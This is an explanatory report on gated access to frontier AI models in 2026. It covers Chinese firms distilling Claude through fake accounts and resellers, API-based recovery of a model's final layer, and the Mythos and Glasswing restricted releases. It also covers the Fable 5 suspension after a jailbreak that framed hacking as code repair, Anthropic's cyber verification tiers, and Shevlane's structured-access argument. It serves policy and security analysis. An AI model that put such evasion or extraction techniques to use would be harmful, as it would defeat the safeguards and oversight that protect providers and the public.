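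Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One of its customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly sent internal code and working passwords to Anthropic. Like AI Dungeon's players, these customers did not know which companies were handling their text.

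### The replies from China

When *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the accusation in June, Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who considered the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation was common throughout the industry. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

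In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) reported the allegation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both claims could be true, but the second makes the denial less convincing.

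In September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a Chinese ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them.

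American companies have lobbied their government instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that this was because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A ban on training competing models is a contract term, and a company that opens accounts under false names has little reason to respect it.

### How much ability a copy gains

Counting exchanges is much easier than measuring how much a student model learns from them. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but says public information does not show how much this helps them. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, because their engineers are also innovative. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it cannot reproduce a whole model.

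Experts disagreed about Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence of distillation, and some praised the model's technical innovations. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models improve only by learning from American ones. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

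K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in a British test of hacking skills, and weaker at mathematics. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. That would fit what Gudibande and colleagues found, since their imitations improved only on the kinds of task their examples covered. But Moonshot could have got the same pattern without copying anyone, by concentrating its own training on coding and other popular uses.

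Anthropic says that distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also reports that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This differs from the 2023 result, perhaps because examples of careful reasoning help with many kinds of problem, and because today's student models start with more knowledge. But Anthropic's report gives no scores for these experiments, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The most convincing evidence would be published results from two copies of the same base model, one trained with the collected exchanges and one without.

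A student model is less safe if it does not also learn to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to illicit copies, but Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations became less toxic because they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. The difference may depend on what data the copier collects. General conversations include refusals, while a company that wants programming skills will collect mostly programming data and can delete any refusals. A student also cannot inherit the teacher's content filters and account monitoring, because these are separate from the model.

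### Recovering some of the weights

Distillation copies a model's behavior but normally doesn't reveal its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that some weights can also be recovered through an API. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer, which scores each possible next token, of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovered layer was mathematically equivalent to the original, though not identical number for number.

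"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also found the widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, meaning how many numbers each uses internally to represent a token. The widths, which OpenAI had never confirmed, were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The paper also found the width of the much more popular gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

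The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it would have 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Nobody could run a model with only that layer. But knowing a model's width helps competitors estimate its size, and the researchers worried that someone might extend the attack to recover more of the model.

The researchers had OpenAI's permission to recover its models' weights, deleted the data afterwards, and warned every affected provider they knew of. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

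### What it costs to prevent copying

The more information an API returns, the more useful it is to customers and to anyone copying the model. Customers needed to see the probability of each label to use OpenAI's first content filter properly. Researchers also use probabilities, for example to measure a model's confidence. But detailed probabilities give a copier more information than the text alone. Letting customers fine-tune a gated model is also useful, but Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that it can weaken the model's safety training.

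In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues judged that most defences against imitation reduced the quality of a service too much to be practical. Companies have since adopted several of these defences, and each has drawbacks for honest customers.

| Countermeasure | How it hinders copying | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Each account yields fewer examples | Busy customers have to wait or ask for more |
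| Account and identity checks | Fake accounts are harder to open | Less privacy, and more work before starting |
| Classifiers that look for copying | The company can block requests and ban accounts | Some legitimate work looks like copying |
| Withholding probabilities | Each answer contains less information | Harder to measure a model's confidence |
| Summarising the reasoning | The student sees less of how the teacher solved a problem | Harder to check how the model reached an answer |

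Rate limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, so each averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A busy software company could send more than that. If Anthropic halved the limit, legitimate businesses would get less done, but someone copying the model could open twice as many accounts.

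Checking accounts is more promising because it makes each new account harder to get. Anthropic can now require suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters posed as these most often. Unfortunately, real students, researchers and founders are also the people who most need cheap, easy access.

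A copier's individual requests can look normal, but tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts reveal the copying. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to an organisation and ban them as a group. Resellers make this harder by mixing the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Toner warns that stricter measures are likely to flag legitimate customers too, and that companies have to balance these measures against easy access to their products. Anthropic has not published how often its classifiers flag legitimate customers.

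No API control can stop a developer from buying conversations that other people have already had with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers these purchases much harder to stop than direct attacks. Gudibande and colleagues did not have to pay for the conversations they used, because people had posted them online.

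Some countermeasures seem to have worked. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's stricter safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. One company's precautions can therefore push copiers towards its competitors.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos, which it offers only to vetted customers. Yet Ruberry also reported that Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right on both points, restricting access to Mythos did not stop Z.ai from reaching similar hacking ability by other means.

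## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol: access for vetted customers only

Advance approval of customers returned about three and a half years after OpenAI dropped it for ordinary applications. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it only to organisations it had chosen. By the end of June, the US government was also deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

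### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Attackers need both, while defenders can often repair a flaw without building an exploit. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was therefore much more useful to defenders than to attackers. It was good at finding flaws but turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the test was repeated.

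In another test, they ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Tier 1 was a basic crash, and tier 5 was complete control of what the program did next. Opus 4.6 got as far as tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs, all of which had the latest security fixes.

Mythos Preview was also cheap enough for a criminal gang to afford and easy enough to use without an expert. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, went to bed, and had a working exploit in the morning.

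Claude Mythos became skilled at hacking through general improvements in programming and reasoning, though Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. The company therefore could not easily sell those improvements without the hacking skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to build complete attacks as a main reason for the restricted release.

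Some people suspected a publicity stunt. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users compared the announcement with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. But this time outsiders could test the model early on. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once.

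The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies to weakly defended systems. Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The model's abilities were real, although the sceptics were right that Anthropic benefited from the attention.

### Project Glasswing

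Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software much of the world relies on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

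Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted defenders to fix the most important software before similar models became widely available. It hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

Starting with large software companies made sense for this purpose, because organisations such as hospitals rely on companies like Microsoft to repair their operating systems. But smaller software companies outside the programme had to protect their code with weaker models, while some of their largest competitors had Mythos.

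On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. The company could not hand-pick that many, so it needed either a faster way to vet applicants or a model safe enough to release to everyone.

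### The executive order and the ban on foreign users

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security on the same day. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), government agencies would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together.

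Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, the president had changed his mind about a stronger version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government began restricting models well before then.

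On 9 June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). When someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or another risky subject, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

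Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control rules. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic took both models offline for all customers to make sure it complied. An account normally shows who pays the bill, but not the citizenship of everyone who uses it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

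The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration of the method that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak.

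Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, though the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were sufficient grounds for recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

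Anthropic was defending its own product, so its description of the evidence deserves some caution. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

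### Two decisions on 26 June

Two weeks after the ban, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 remained restricted. Officials may have restored only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because they trusted a short list of known American organisations more than a filter that had to work against the whole public. But if the jailbreak unlocked nothing that other models couldn't do, keeping Fable 5 offline didn't protect anyone.

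On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model so far, and limited access to about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) describes it as the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed access list, which went further than the voluntary review in the executive order. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

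Officials had grown more worried about hacking since Anthropic's warning in April, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Sacks blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington by saying, as Sacks put it, that he had created "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks also acknowledged that the model had advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had cited those abilities to justify its own restrictions, which probably made it harder to object when the government wanted restrictions too.

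The evidence that Sol was dangerous was weaker than the evidence for Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome, and some of the components of an exploit, but it did not assemble a complete attack on its own. It therefore stayed below "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests could not anticipate every way people might combine the model with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for releasing it in phases.

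OpenAI nevertheless opposed making government approval the long-term default, because that requirement kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI obviously wanted to sell its model to more people, but its point about defenders has merit, since 20 customers can protect only a small part of the world's software.

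Others criticised how the government made its decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, said the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her full statement appears in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Stamos thought restricting American models would help China.

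### The trusted-partner list

The government's role in choosing Sol's customers was unclear. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which customers were participating, while Fortune (2026) and others reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI did not name the customers publicly. It linked the arrangement to the executive order, but the framework the order called for did not yet exist.

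The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but found that outsiders were confused about who qualified. Companies that wanted to join had little guidance, whereas developers frustrated by OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 could at least read its guidelines and ask its staff about them.

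The confusion also made it harder to judge whether the list improved security. Outsiders could not tell whether it was made up of organisations that maintain critical software, which would fit Glasswing's reasoning, or of firms with good political connections. Levi and colleagues add that developers who stay out of the voluntary scheme may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to models as trusted partners. This puts some pressure on companies to take part.

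### How a customer gets vetted

The companies' own programmes are more transparent. On 26 September van de Meer (2026), who runs a German technology blog, described in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how a classifier interrupted his security work. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer and labelled the session "cyber", and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. That day he went through Anthropic's verification programme, which included an identity check, and got access for security research.

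He also pointed out that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never wrote or saw can trigger them. AI Dungeon's players had a similar problem in 2021. The consequences are milder now, since the user temporarily gets a weaker model instead of losing an account.

In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with this verification programme and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cyber work, so security professionals have a strong reason to apply. All tiers include the same models. The higher tiers block less but have stricter identity checks and security requirements, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean guide to the programme.

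| Tier | Who it is for | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Watching networks for intruders, responding to attacks, analysing malware |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed |
| Specialized Access | Project Glasswing's existing members, among others | Work on especially sensitive systems, such as flight software |

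The tiers reflect how much harm a dishonest customer could do. Someone who analyses malware mostly needs explanations of code, while a penetration tester needs a model that can break into computer systems, a capability that criminals would also want. OpenAI's reviewers made a similar judgement about GPT-3 applications when they asked how open-ended each one was.

Participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor them for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Data retention can be a problem for security firms, whose requests may describe unpatched flaws in their clients' systems. Some customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them for now. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its checks on data stored with the customer.

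By 15 December, customers with Defense Access must stop using API keys and switch to a phishing-resistant login. This closes a gap, because anyone who steals an API key can use the relaxed model without passing an identity check.

This vetting is harder to fool than OpenAI's old form, which relied mostly on what developers said about themselves. But a real security professional can still lie about their purpose, and many legitimate tasks look the same as an attack. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) supports the extra bureaucracy but points out that it gives Anthropic a lot of discretion over what counts as responsible research.

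Customers have limited ways to challenge a decision. After a false positive, van de Meer could send feedback, rephrase the request or accept the weaker model's answer. OpenAI built a second check into Sol. A classifier that flags a possible serious violation can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. This should correct some mistakes automatically, though it delays the response. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no comparable remedy, since even Anthropic had not received a detailed explanation.

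OpenAI also vetted security customers, but admitted many more than Anthropic. Neowin contrasted Anthropic's select few with the thousands of developers in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for defenders of critical infrastructure, more tightly. Sam Altman announced it on 30 April, about three weeks after Mythos Preview, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026).

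### How later models came out

Sol's restrictions lasted 13 days. OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests, and launched it with reviews of suspicious accounts and classifiers that check answers as the model writes them. It had also used more than 700,000 processor-hours for automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

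The companies used similar phased or divided releases for the stronger models that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Members of Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, until 12 June |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners, until 12 June; a small group again from 26 June |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers; the public from 9 July |
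| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public for Fable, vetted organisations for Mythos |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Some organisations first, then others in phases |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public for Fable, vetted organisations for Mythos |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

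OpenAI then released Astra in phases, limited its hacking help to defence, and gradually opened the more advanced functions through Daybreak, a programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (2026). The Critical rating therefore led OpenAI to stage access to the model rather than keep it to itself, as DeepMind had done with Gopher.

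Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetted customers now get that model with some of the filters switched off. The public gets nearly everything the model can do apart from the restricted skills, and both versions cost the same. But anyone with an ordinary Fable account could reach those skills with a successful jailbreak.

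The most dangerous skills also spread to cheaper models. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a hacking test on which Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Restricting only Mythos would soon have missed other models with similar skills, which helps explain why Anthropic's verification programme covers Opus and Sonnet as well.

In August, Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws. The change, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, applied to customers on its Enterprise plan, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. A scanner is much harder to misuse than an open text box, although someone could still submit code they had copied or stolen. By 30 November, verified American public-sector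 security teams could use Mythos 5.2 directly on an Amazon cloud service for government, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### What defenders did with the head start

Defenders used their early access to find flaws. By 2 June, Glasswing's first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious ones. By October, the members had 129,000 verified findings and Anthropic's own scans had produced another 5,500, according to Anthropic figures reported by claudenews.

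Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them out, so that maintainers would not receive too many false alarms. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. The model was therefore quite good at sorting its findings by severity, but people still had to confirm each flaw, write and test a repair, and get users to install it.

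The best early figure for repairs comes from CyberScoop, which reports that customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is good news for defenders, but the tool was then running on the publicly available Opus 4.8, so the figure is little evidence of whether restricting Mythos helps. CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

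Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that Glasswing's members had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic started offering open-source projects free regular scans and sent engineers to help protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In August it had also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security.

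The head start had some value, since each flaw that users patched before attackers found it left attackers one fewer way in. The number of findings does not measure how often this happened, because a verified flaw may still be unpatched. A much more informative measure would be the share of serious flaws that users had patched by the time attackers got a comparable model. If that share was low, Anthropic could have achieved more by spending money and effort on repairs earlier, even if its partners had found fewer flaws.

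### Comparison with GPT-3's private beta

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2020. OpenAI had feared disinformation, then found that most of the misuse it caught was of other kinds. Anthropic measured what Mythos Preview could do before it announced the model, and the British government's testers soon confirmed that the model could carry out attacks. These tests measured the model's ability, not how often customers would misuse it. The evidence was strong for the decision on Mythos Preview, weaker for the one on Sol, and apparently very weak for the ban on Fable 5.

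OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-3, and it had a financial reason to admit more customers. Anthropic also chose Glasswing's members on its own, but from June both companies needed the government's cooperation. Officials do not earn money from each new customer, so they may be more willing to refuse access. They can also favour or punish companies for political reasons. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. That dispute makes an unexplained ban harder to trust. But the government also restricted Sol, even though it had a better relationship with OpenAI, so politics was probably not the whole explanation.

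Rivals also caught up much sooner than they had with GPT-3. AI21 opened access to a model of GPT-3's size 14 months after GPT-3's launch, and a comparable model that anyone could download took about two years or more to appear. OpenAI announced Sol 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and reported that Sol was competitive with it on a test of exploit development while using about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June, 24 days before Sol's announcement, that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

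Sol came with safeguards, so its release was a less serious deadline for defenders than the arrival of an open-weight model with similar skills. According to Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, such a model had arrived by September, only five months after Project Glasswing began.

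## Structured access: the case for gated release and the objections

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the reasoning for structured access, which means letting people use an AI system at arm's length, under rules the developer can enforce, while preventing them from altering or rebuilding it. Its main example was GPT-3's API. Four years later, Anthropic made a similar arrangement when it let chosen organisations use Mythos without giving them its weights. Critics generally accept that a developer has more control over a hosted model than over a downloaded one, but they doubt that companies use this control mainly for safety, that it achieves much while other models are open, or that companies should have it at all.

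### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane starts from the premise that some AI capabilities would do harm if everyone had them, which he assumes more than he proves. He compares AI with DNA synthesis. Some laboratories print DNA to order, sending customers the DNA but keeping the machine that makes it. This service helps researchers but could also help someone make a biological weapon, so the laboratories have to screen orders.

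He then argues that people can use a model without possessing it. A model's weights are information that can be copied and inspected, but on the right computer they are also a tool for tasks such as writing essays or sorting social media posts. A hosted service lets people use the tool while keeping the information private, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

Developers cannot get the same result by publishing only part of their work. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts secret, but know-how is harder to divide into harmless and harmful parts. Microsoft researchers tried a similar approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This stopped people who could not replace the code, but anyone who found a substitute online had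 full use of the model.

The next premise is that a developer can restrict what people do with a hosted model. Shevlane distinguishes restrictions built into the model from rules about who may use it and why. To prevent a model from diagnosing patients, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to make diagnoses. Turning them away leaves the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else. The developer must also prevent customers from fine-tuning the restrictions away or training a copy on the model's answers. Shevlane suggested quotas to prevent such copying, but they have since proved weak against companies with thousands of accounts.

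Finally, Shevlane argues that structured access works best in the cloud. Researchers have tried to protect models that run on a user's own hardware, for instance by encrypting the weights or by making the model fail if anyone alters it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, though it may be necessary for products such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on an internet connection. In the cloud, a developer can watch how people use the model and later change the rules or withdraw the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of his proposal, relates this ability to change course to the Collingridge dilemma: by the time people can see what a technology does to society, it is too late to reverse the effects.

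The premises about possession and the cloud have held up well, as OpenAI showed when it relaxed its length limits and Anthropic when it took Fable 5 offline. The premise about restricting use is weaker, because it requires the developer to recognise harmful use. A commenter on apc's Alignment Forum link to Shevlane's summary pointed out that thorough monitoring takes a lot of work and that people with prohibited aims have good reason to hide them. The argument also leaves open which models are dangerous enough to need a gate.

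### What researchers can see

Structured access does not require complete secrecy. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send a developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Developers could also give trusted researchers logins that show more than ordinary customers see, and let them study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Shevlane leaves open how much outsiders can see before they know enough to copy the model.

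Hosted access has made some research harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that companies regularly retire old models, so other researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments. Safety measures can also hinder research, as with one team that needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including their abusive comments.

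A developer could solve both problems by keeping old versions available and giving approved researchers an unfiltered version, but this costs money and brings in little revenue. A commenter on the Alignment Forum added that good research tools are hard to build and that companies may not want to share theirs. Shevlane's answer to the criticism from researchers is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on companies doing work they have little commercial reason to do. He suggests that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

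### Safety and commercial interest

Selling access while keeping the weights private is also a good way to make money from a model. Giansiracusa (2022), a mathematician at Bentley University, criticised OpenAI on these grounds in *In the Name of Openness*, shortly after Meta released OPT-175B, and called GPT-3 "application open but research closed". OpenAI had first presented GPT-3 as something it had to supervise closely, then opened it to anyone willing to pay. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could examine the network itself.

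Withholding the weights while selling access through an API was odd if the main danger was mass-produced misinformation, because a propagandist needs the text, not the weights. Giansiracusa noted that the cheapest version already produced 10,000 words for a cent. Preventing misuse therefore depended mostly on OpenAI's monitoring, which Giansiracusa expected to face the same difficulties as content moderation on social media.

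Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial reasons for the API, but a safeguard can work even if the company profits from it. A better test of a company's motives is whether it keeps restrictions that lose it customers. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it banned adult content but dropped its waitlist soon after a competitor opened a similar model to everyone. If companies relax their rules under competition, governments can set a minimum that applies to all of them. Shevlane compares this with laws against selling alcohol to children, which work without requiring shopkeepers to give up their profits.

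### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When a company says its model is too dangerous to publish, the company itself is usually the main source of evidence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, give an example in *Beyond the Binary*. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but did not disclose the specific tests and thresholds behind this judgement. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

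General benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so DeepSeek's R1 may have been less dangerous than Anthropic's model despite its higher scores. For the same reason, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too careless. Özcan and colleagues conclude that there is no way to verify whether companies follow their own safety rules or whether those rules work.

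Publishing the weights would let many more people test a model. Kapoor and colleagues value this but caution that weights reveal neither the training data nor how people use the model. Publication is also a risky way to find out whether a model is dangerous. It is safer to give independent testers access before or soon after release, as happened when the British government's testers confirmed what Mythos Preview could do.

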